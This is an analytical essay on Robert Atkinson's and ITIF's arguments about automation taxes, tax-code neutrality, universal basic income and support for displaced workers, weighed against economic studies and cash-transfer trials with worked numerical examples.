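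In "Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?", Daron Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo conclude that American firms automate too much. Ideally, they would tax labour at about 18 percent and capital at about 27 percent, which they estimate would raise employment by 4 percent and make a robot tax unnecessary. If Congress cannot change those rates, they recommend an automation tax of about 10 percent, so that firms would automate a task only if doing so cut its cost by more than 10 percent. Automating tasks that are barely worth automating today saves little money, so society loses little if people keep doing them.

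Unlike the tax Atkinson attacks, their proposal is meant to encourage firms to invest more in machines for work that machines already do well, and less in replacing people at the margin. If Congress could also adjust capital taxes, they would cut those taxes slightly and raise the automation tax to 12.9 percent.

### Atkinson's replies on tax bias

In October 2025, the Senate staff's report on AI and jobs cited a Brookings study, apparently this one, as evidence that the tax code favours automation. Atkinson disagreed in ITIF's *Bernie Sanders’ Worker Dystopia*. He wrote that companies can deduct labour costs in the first year, but generally could not do the same for equipment until the 2025 tax law.

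That is wrong for much of the previous decade. The 2017 tax law let firms deduct the full cost of most equipment immediately until the end of 2022, and Atkinson asked Congress in his 2019 report to make this provision permanent. According to the Tax Foundation, a Washington think tank, the law then reduced this immediate deduction to 80 percent of the cost in 2023, 60 percent in 2024 and 40 percent in 2025. His statement is true of full expensing in those years, but in 2024 a firm could still deduct 68 percent of the cost of a machine depreciated over five years in the first year, counting ordinary depreciation on the remainder.

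The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of 2025 permanently restored full expensing for most equipment bought after January 19 of that year. It also made the immediate deduction of domestic research costs permanent. Atkinson therefore got the first half of his 2019 request, but not the second, a general investment tax credit. The credit would have been worth more, since in the example expensing saves the firm about $2,300 compared with depreciation, while a 10 percent credit would take $10,000 off its tax bill.

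With expensing in place, the profit tax treats the worker and the machine alike, so the dispute is now mainly about the other taxes on work. Atkinson argues that payroll tax does not make workers more expensive, because employers pass it on through lower pay. If the firm in the example is willing to spend $107,650 on the work, then without the tax the worker would earn that full amount and the firm would have the same reasons to automate as before.

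This is a serious argument, but it requires wages to adjust fully. The study Atkinson cites for it, by Jonathan Gruber and Alan Krueger, concerns workers' compensation insurance, and workers may accept lower pay more readily in return for insurance they value than because of a tax. An employer also cannot cut the pay of someone who already earns the minimum wage, which Atkinson wants to raise from $7.25 to at least $12 an hour. And his argument that robots would not reduce pay relied on wages being sticky, or slow to change. The two positions are consistent only if wages adjust eventually but not at once, in which case payroll tax does encourage automation until they adjust.

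Zwick (2020), in *Comments on “Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?”*, raises a different objection, noting that Acemoglu and colleagues assume the supply of capital responds to taxes about as much as the supply of labour does. Their elasticity for capital is 0.65, so when investors keep 1 percent more of their return, they supply 0.65 percent more capital. Estimates from bonus depreciation range from 6 to 14. If those estimates are more accurate, a higher tax on capital would shrink investment much more than Acemoglu and colleagues assume, and their case for the tax would be considerably weaker.

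Zwick also doubts that bonus depreciation explains much automation, because it changes only the timing of deductions. If the firm in the example discounted at 3 percent instead of 7, expensing would save it about $1,100. He expects firms to avoid an automation tax by redescribing what their machines do, which would keep accountants employed. Consultants already help companies relabel parts of buildings as equipment to claim the bonus.

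### Whether the code should be neutral

Atkinson thinks the tax code should favour machines, whether or not it does now. He says economists who want a neutral code care about dividing today's resources well and neglect growth. His main reason is spillovers, the benefits of an investment that go to people other than the investor. Workers who learn to use a new machine take that knowledge to their next employer, and firms pick up ideas from one another at trade shows. He claims a firm captures only about half the total return on new equipment.

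If he is right, firms buy too few machines. A machine might cost $8,000 a year and be worth $6,000 a year to the firm that buys it and another $6,000 to other firms. The firm would not buy it, although it would produce $12,000 of benefits for $8,000. A subsidy of a little over $2,000 a year would make the machine worth buying, while a robot tax would discourage firms further from buying machines.

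The studies Atkinson cites are better evidence that spillovers exist than they are for the figure of one half. By his account, Lorin Hitt found that spillovers from information technology were almost as large as the benefit to the firm, and Bart van Ark found even larger ones from new capital equipment. Xavier Sala-i-Martin found that equipment has about four times the effect on growth of other investment, but this does not show who receives the gains, and it could partly reflect fast-growing countries buying more equipment. Atkinson concedes that critics have challenged another source he cites, by Brad DeLong and Larry Summers. His note cites a paper called "Optimal Rules for Patent Races" for Kenneth Judd's argument that equipment deserves a subsidy because its makers charge too much.

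None of these studies, as he describes them, is specifically about robots, and all predate modern AI. Spillovers from learning should also shrink as a machine becomes common, since a firm learns little when a neighbour buys the same kind of robot it already owns. The argument therefore justifies help for new kinds of equipment better than a permanent subsidy for all equipment. A complete account would also subtract the costs that automation imposes on others, such as displaced workers' lost earnings.

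Atkinson's favourite example of economists' devotion to neutrality is a 1979 paper by Alan Auerbach and Summers. They estimated that a 12 percent investment tax credit would increase the stock of equipment by 18 percent and, Atkinson says, increase GDP. They still opposed the credit because it would raise interest rates and draw money away from buildings. Congress abolished the credit in 1986.

Atkinson is entitled to accept their estimate and reject their advice, but he makes the effect on housing sound smaller than they did. He describes it as slightly fewer housing starts, yet quotes their estimate that keeping the credit would eliminate another one million homes. He adds that America later built too many houses before the crash of 2008. But elsewhere in the same report he blames expensive housing for the fall in labour's share of income, and a policy that reduced construction would presumably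 make housing more expensive. Summers has been consistent in opposing both the subsidy for machines in 1979 and the tax on them in 2017.

Atkinson's other reason for favouring machines is foreign competition. He cites a Taiwanese tax credit for automation that cost the government NT$7.8 billion but brought in NT$13.3 billion through faster growth. One programme in one country is weak evidence that such credits pay for themselves. The risk that a robot tax would drive investment abroad is more plausible, and some economists who favour the tax acknowledge it.

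### When a robot tax would be worth its cost

In standard tax theory, a government that can set its other taxes at their ideal levels has no reason to discourage machines. The theoretical case for a robot tax therefore depends on limits to how well the government can set those taxes, or on a cost that firms ignore.

In "Should Robots Be Taxed?" (2022), João Guerreiro, Sergio Rebelo and Pedro Teles consider workers in routine jobs who are too old to change occupation. Robots reduce these workers' pay, and the government cannot target compensation to them because it cannot base income tax on occupation. A robot tax helps by sustaining demand for their work. Young people can still choose other careers, so the best tax falls to zero once the older workers retire. The argument fails if displaced workers can easily move to other jobs, or if the government can identify and compensate them directly.

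Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning (2023) also assumed a government that cares about inequality and has limited means of redistributing income. They estimated that the best tax would be between 1 and 3.7 percent of a robot's value, and found that it could shrink as automation spread. The estimate would be lower for a country where robots widen pay gaps less. On a $100,000 machine, the tax would be $1,000 to $3,700. Replacing expensing with five-year depreciation would alone cost the firm in the example $2,300, which is within that range. Gates suggested a much larger tax, at a level similar to the tax on the worker.

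In *The AI Layoff Trap*, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026) argue for a far larger tax, for reasons that do not depend on a concern for inequality. They start from the premise that workers are also customers. A firm that replaces a worker keeps the whole saving, but when the worker spends less, every firm in the industry loses sales.

The model's illustrative example has seven firms in an industry. A worker costs $100,000 and AI can do the job for $30,000, so a firm that automates the job saves $70,000. The displaced worker recovers only 30 percent of the lost income and would have spent half of the rest on the industry's products, so the industry loses $35,000 in sales. The firm that automated bears a seventh of this loss, or $5,000, so it will keep automating until the cost of fitting AI into the next job reaches $65,000. If all seven firms decided together, they would count the full $35,000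 loss and stop when that cost reached $35,000.

If the cost of automating a job rises steadily from nothing for the easiest job to $100,000 for the hardest, the firms automate 65 percent of jobs, though they would earn more by automating only 35 percent. A tax of $30,000 per automated job, equal to the sales that the other six firms lose, would correct this. Competition makes the problem worse because each firm bears a smaller share of the damage when there are more firms. Atkinson counts on competition to pass the gains from automation on to customers, but in this model competition causes the excess automation.

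The result holds only if displaced workers do not fully recover their old income. If they recover all of it, the excess automation disappears. If they move to better-paid jobs, as Atkinson hopes, firms automate too little and the right policy is a subsidy. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas consider this unlikely, because workers who lost their jobs in the past suffered large and lasting losses of earnings.

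The model's main weakness is that it treats money that leaves the industry as lost. It initially assumes that owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. If they spent half, firms in the example would still automate about 61 percent of jobs. But owners who spend their profits on restaurant meals or new buildings create demand in other industries, which the model leaves out. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that including other industries would make the problem worse, since laid-off workers cut their spending everywhere. That follows only if the people who gain from automation spend less of the money than the workers would have. The model also has no central bank to make up for weak demand.

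They acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced enough workers to test their theory. Falling profits in industries with mass layoffs would be the sign, because cutting costs normally raises profits. They also accept that a tax in one country could push automation abroad, and suggest adjusting for the tax at the border, as some governments do with carbon.

In their model, UBI would not reduce automation, because people receive the same payment whether or not they lose their jobs. Wage insurance would reduce excess automation because it replaces part of the income laid-off workers lose when they take lower-paid jobs.

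## His case against basic income and his plan for displaced workers

Atkinson thinks UBI would harm people who lose their jobs to automation. In *How to Reform Worker-Training and Adjustment Policies* (2018), he predicted that it would cause the large-scale unemployment its advocates fear, because the government would pay people to be idle instead of helping them into new jobs. In *UBI*, a March 2026 ITIF post, he added that the longer people are out of work, the longer they tend to stay out. He also considers UBI unnecessary. In a 2020 essay for American Compass, he called it "the new opiate of the unemployed masses" and argued that jobs will never run out because human needs never will.

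### What UBI would cost

ITIF also objects to the cost of basic income. In *Never Mind COVID-19* (January 2021), it put the cost at $3 trillion a year and complained that much of the money would go to people who don't need it. The figure fits Andrew Yang's proposal of $1,000 a month. The 2020 census counted about 258 million adults, and paying each of them $12,000 a year would take $3.1 trillion, about 90 percent of what the federal government collected in 2020.

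The net cost is much lower, because many people would pay for their own UBI through higher taxes. Suppose the government funds it with a 20 percent tax on income. Someone earning $30,000 pays $6,000 and receives $12,000, a gain of $6,000. Someone earning $90,000 pays $18,000 and receives $12,000, a loss of $6,000. The government pays out $24,000, but only $6,000 moves from one person to the other. This also resolves much of the complaint about targeting, because the higher earner pays the UBI back in tax. But both people keep 20 cents less of each extra dollar they earn, which gives them a reason to work less.

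ITIF has a better argument when it compares UBI with unemployment insurance, which pays out more in a recession and goes only to people without work. $100 billion would provide less than $400 each if it were split among all adults, but about $14,000 each if it went only to seven million unemployed people.

### Whether people stop working

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, helped fund the most thorough American trial of cash payments. In *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024) followed 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 with low or moderate incomes in Texas and Illinois. For three years, two nonprofits gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the rest. The larger payment equaled about 40 percent of an average participant's household income.

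According to the results revised in January 2026, the payments lowered labour market participation by 4.1 percentage points and working time by one to two hours a week. Recipients' income from other sources fell by about $1,800 a year. Their partners cut their hours about as much as the recipients did, so for every dollar a household received, its other income fell by about 28 cents. Recipients spent most of the extra time on leisure and did not find better jobs.

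Atkinson is therefore right that people work less when they receive cash, but a fall of 5 to 6 percent in hours and income is far from mass idleness. The trial also gives some support to his worry about long absences. Spells without a job lasted 7.8 months on average in the comparison group, and the payments lengthened them by 0.8 months. Vivalt and colleagues call this increase small compared with the effect of extending unemployment benefits. That is to be expected, because a person who gives up $400 a week in benefits to take a job paying $700 gains only $300, whereas someone on UBI gains the whole $700. Unemployment insurance does require people to look for work, but Atkinson can't prefer it to UBI on incentives alone.

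Smaller trials have produced mixed results. Corinth and Mayhew (2026), in *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots*, reviewed 30 randomized American pilots and found that, on average, they raised the share of people employed by 0.8 percentage points. The four largest, which included more than half of all recipients, lowered it by an average of 3.2 points. The large pilots deserve more weight because half of the 30 paid 151 people or fewer. Pilots with known dropout rates lost an average of 37 percent of their participants.

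Since 1982 Alaska has paid every resident a permanent yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. Jones and Marinescu (2022), in *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers*, compared Alaska with a synthetic control, a weighted mix of other states chosen to resemble Alaska before the dividend began. They found no effect on employment, but part-time work rose by 1.8 percentage points. They suggest that residents' local spending created jobs, which offset any fall in employment from people choosing to work less.

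But the dividend was only $1,606 in 2019, too little to live on, and Alaskans did not have to pay higher taxes to fund it. The Texas and Illinois payments were larger but temporary, and few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month. Nobody has tested a permanent, tax-funded UBI large enough to live on, and it could reduce work by more than any of these studies suggest. *Resilient by Design* points out that a drop in work would matter less if jobs became scarce anyway. It proposes insurance and retraining if AI causes a short spell of unemployment, and an income guarantee if joblessness lasts.

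### Waiting for 10 percent unemployment

In the March 2026 post, Atkinson asks UBI's supporters to wake him when unemployment exceeds 10 percent in a quarter without a recession, and offers to bet that this will never happen. It already happened in 1983. The National Bureau of Economic Research, which dates American recessions, puts the end of one in November 1982, and unemployment averaged 10.4 percent in the first quarter of 1983 and 10.1 percent in the second. The cause was a deep recession that followed very high interest rates, not automation, so Atkinson could fairly ask for a stricter test. But the test as he states it cannot distinguish unemployment caused by automation from unemployment that lingers in a slow recovery.

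The unemployment rate could also miss real job losses, because it leaves out people who have stopped looking for work. In a labour force of 1,000 people with 43 unemployed, the rate is 4.3 percent. If 100 more lose their jobs and all keep looking, the rate rises to 14.3 percent. If 60 of those 100 stop looking, it rises only to 8.8 percent, although more than a tenth of the jobs have gone. The share of people aged 25 to 54 who have a job would be a better measure.

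ITIF complained in its 2021 post that the government had been slow to get emergency money to people during the pandemic, and that many states' unemployment websites did not meet basic standards. If the government waits until unemployment has passed 10 percent to start building a payment system, it will probably be late again.

### Living on twenty hours' work a year

Even if AI took all the work, Atkinson sees no clear problem. A car might then cost $50 and a haircut 10 cents, so people could live well on 10 or 20 hours of work a year.

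This assumes that wages hold up while prices collapse. If a machine cuts hair for 10 cents, a barber who takes half an hour per haircut cannot charge much more, and so earns about 20 cents an hour. Twenty hours would bring in $4, and buying the $50 car would take 250 hours of work. Atkinson's arithmetic works only if customers pay extra for a human. At $20 an hour, the barber would earn $400 in twenty hours, enough for eight cars, but probably not everyone could find work of that kind.

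Some economists do expect output to grow without wages keeping up. Anthropic cites work by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh on scenarios in which output doubles but wages collapse. Nor would everything become cheap. The Economist, in a passage that The Sling quotes, warned that AI companies could bid up the price of land and energy, so that people's earnings would buy less. A person with no shares or land would then need income from somewhere other than work. If machines made most goods as abundant as Atkinson imagines, providing that income would take only a small part of what the economy produced, so his scenario is a better argument for UBI than against it.

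### The 2018 plan

Atkinson wants the government to do much more for people who lose their jobs. His 2018 plan aims for full employment, better skills before a layoff, income protection after one, and help finding new work.

He starts with full employment because retraining is useless without jobs to train for. He wants Federal Reserve governors who give employment more weight relative to inflation, and more federal money for struggling regions. Each state would concentrate the money on two to six "growth poles", places large enough to attract employers and close enough for people nearby to commute. He sympathises with workers who refuse to leave their families for a low-paid job a thousand miles away. Gene Sperling, a former economic adviser to Presidents Clinton and Obama, also puts jobs first. Sperling (2026), in *On AI*, objects that Silicon Valley leaders promoted UBI as a way to cope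 with permanently higher joblessness instead of trying to prevent it.

To improve skills, Atkinson would have high schools teach more statistics and computing. He would also expand apprenticeships and let people prove what they know without a degree. He argues that firms train too little because competitors can hire the workers they have trained. He would therefore extend the research tax credit to cover training, and would fund training programmes that groups of employers run.

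Atkinson would raise the federal unemployment tax to fund income protection. Employers pay 0.6 percent on the first $7,000 of each worker's wages, or $42 a year. An extra percentage point would add $70. Washington would return much of the money to the states, which would then have less reason to compete for business by keeping taxes and benefits low. He would not copy France and Germany, where unemployed people could draw fairly high benefits for two years, because he thinks their skills decline while they are out of work.

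He prefers wage insurance, which pays people only once they are back at work. It would cover half the gap between a worker's old and new pay for up to two years, and he suggests limiting it to people over 50 who earn less than $50,000 or $75,000. A 55-year-old who lost a $48,000 job and took one at $36,000 would get $6,000 a year, half of the $12,000 gap.

| | Wage | Wage insurance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
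| Old job | $48,000 | none | $48,000 |
| New job, first two years | $36,000 | $6,000 | $42,000 |
| New job, from the third year | $36,000 | none | $36,000 |

The payment makes the lower-paid job easier to accept, but a worker who never finds a new job gets nothing. The earnings limit is a bigger problem now than in 2018, because most of the lawyers and software developers in RAND's forecast earn too much to qualify. Atkinson (2023) himself told a Senate forum that language models might have more impact on some knowledge jobs.

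He would also extend Trade Adjustment Assistance, a programme from 1962 that pays for retraining and income support when workers lose their jobs to foreign competition. His version would cover people displaced by technology or by government decisions, such as the closure of a military base. Someone would then have to decide which layoffs technology caused. The cause is clear when an insurer replaces its clerks with software, but much less clear when a rival loses customers to that insurer and lays off its own clerks. Helping everyone who is laid off would avoid the question but cost more.

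For the fourth aim, helping people find work, Atkinson's proposals include better-funded job centres, personal training accounts and tax incentives for job security councils. Swedish employers pay into these councils, which give laid-off workers counselling and financial support. Atkinson credits the councils with much of Sweden's success in getting over 85 percent of displaced workers into new jobs within a year.

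The United States spends about 0.1 percent of GDP on programmes of this kind, compared with an average of 0.6 percent in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Reaching that average would cost roughly $150 billion a year, about a twentieth of the gross cost of UBI.

### Whether such programmes work

Phil Gramm, a former Republican senator, and Michael Solon of the Hudson Institute oppose even this. They argue in *Government Won't Help the AI Job Transition* that past efforts did little for the workers in transition and raised costs for everyone else.

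The record of Trade Adjustment Assistance partly supports them. The Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers* (2026) concludes that the programme failed to reach many of the workers it was meant to help. Meyers and Besanko, in *Adjusting to Automation*, report that only 37 percent of trainees found work in the occupation they had trained for. An official evaluation in 2012 found that participants earned less after four years than similar workers who did not take part.

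That comparison may understate the programme's benefits, since those who enrol may have the worst prospects. In 2018 the economist Benjamin Hyman avoided this problem by using differences in leniency among the officials who ruled on workers' applications, which made approval partly a matter of luck. He found that approval raised a worker's earnings by about $50,000 over ten years, although the yearly gain had faded by the end.

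Evidence on other retraining is also mixed. A large randomized study of federal programmes, completed in 2017, found that access to training money brought little benefit within 30 months, but that individual help from job-centre staff brought clear gains. Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed trials of programmes that train people for a particular industry and found that earnings rose by 12 to 34 percent. This finding supports Atkinson's preference for training that employers help design. But those programmes screened their applicants and served mainly low-wage workers, so they may do less for a 55-year-old whose occupation is disappearing.

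Wage insurance looks more promising. Trade Adjustment Assistance offered it to workers aged 50 and over, so Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive could compare people just above and just below that age. In 2024 they reported that those who qualified found work sooner and earned more in the long run, enough for the scheme to pay for itself. An earlier Canadian trial, which covered three-quarters of the lost pay, had only a small effect on how quickly people returned to work. We can't tell from either study what would happen if AI displaced workers in many occupations at once.

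Atkinson's plan also relies partly on Trade Adjustment Assistance, which Congress let lapse in July 2022. The Labor Department stopped approving new groups of workers, so lawmakers would have to revive the programme before they could extend it. Higher unemployment benefits would miss many people too. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in 2022 that almost 75 percent of potentially eligible unemployed people did not apply for benefits.

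Others have proposed similar ideas. Third Way's *AI Disruption Plan* calls for a national minimum unemployment benefit, with support that expands automatically when layoffs rise. The economist Robert Litan, who proposed wage insurance with Lori Kletzer in 2001, has now costed a plan for workers displaced by AI. *A detailed, affordable plan for transition insurance in the AI era* presents it as insurance for the move between jobs, which is closer to Atkinson's approach than to UBI.

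### What society owes displaced workers

In his October 2025 reply to Bernie Sanders, published by ITIF, Atkinson wrote that workers deserve retraining and support if they lose their jobs, but not protection from automation. He argued that workers are only one group, and that a country that puts their interests above those of children, retirees and customers will stagnate.

His 2023 statement to the Senate forum gives the example of an insurer that uses AI to process claims and cuts its staff. Suppose it lays off 1,000 clerks who earn $60,000 each and passes the whole $60 million on to five million customers. Ignoring the cost of the software, each customer saves $12 a year. If the clerks all find jobs that pay a quarter less, each loses $15,000 a year, or $15 million in total. The customers could cover that loss for $3 each and still be $9 better off. This is a good argument both for allowing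 the automation and for compensating the clerks more fully than Atkinson's wage insurance would.

Atkinson blames opposition to automation partly on the philosopher John Rawls, who wrote of "achieving objectives that are similarly to everyone's advantage." Atkinson misreads this to mean that an organisation may not automate if even 0.001 percent of society would be hurt. That rule resembles economists' Pareto criterion, under which a change counts as an improvement only if it leaves nobody worse off.

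Rawls's difference principle is less restrictive. It permits inequalities in income and wealth if they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged members of society. It applies to society's main institutions, such as its tax and property laws, not to each company decision. Suppose the poorest group would have $20,000 a year under laws that block automation and $24,000 under laws that allow it, while some factory workers would drop from $60,000 to $45,000. Of the two sets of laws, the principle favours the one that allows automation, despite the factory workers' loss. But if higher taxes on the winners could raise the poorest group to $26,000, it would favour those taxes too.

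Rawls also offers little backing for UBI. He wrote that people who surf all day off Malibu must find a way to support themselves and have no claim on public funds, which is close to Atkinson's view.
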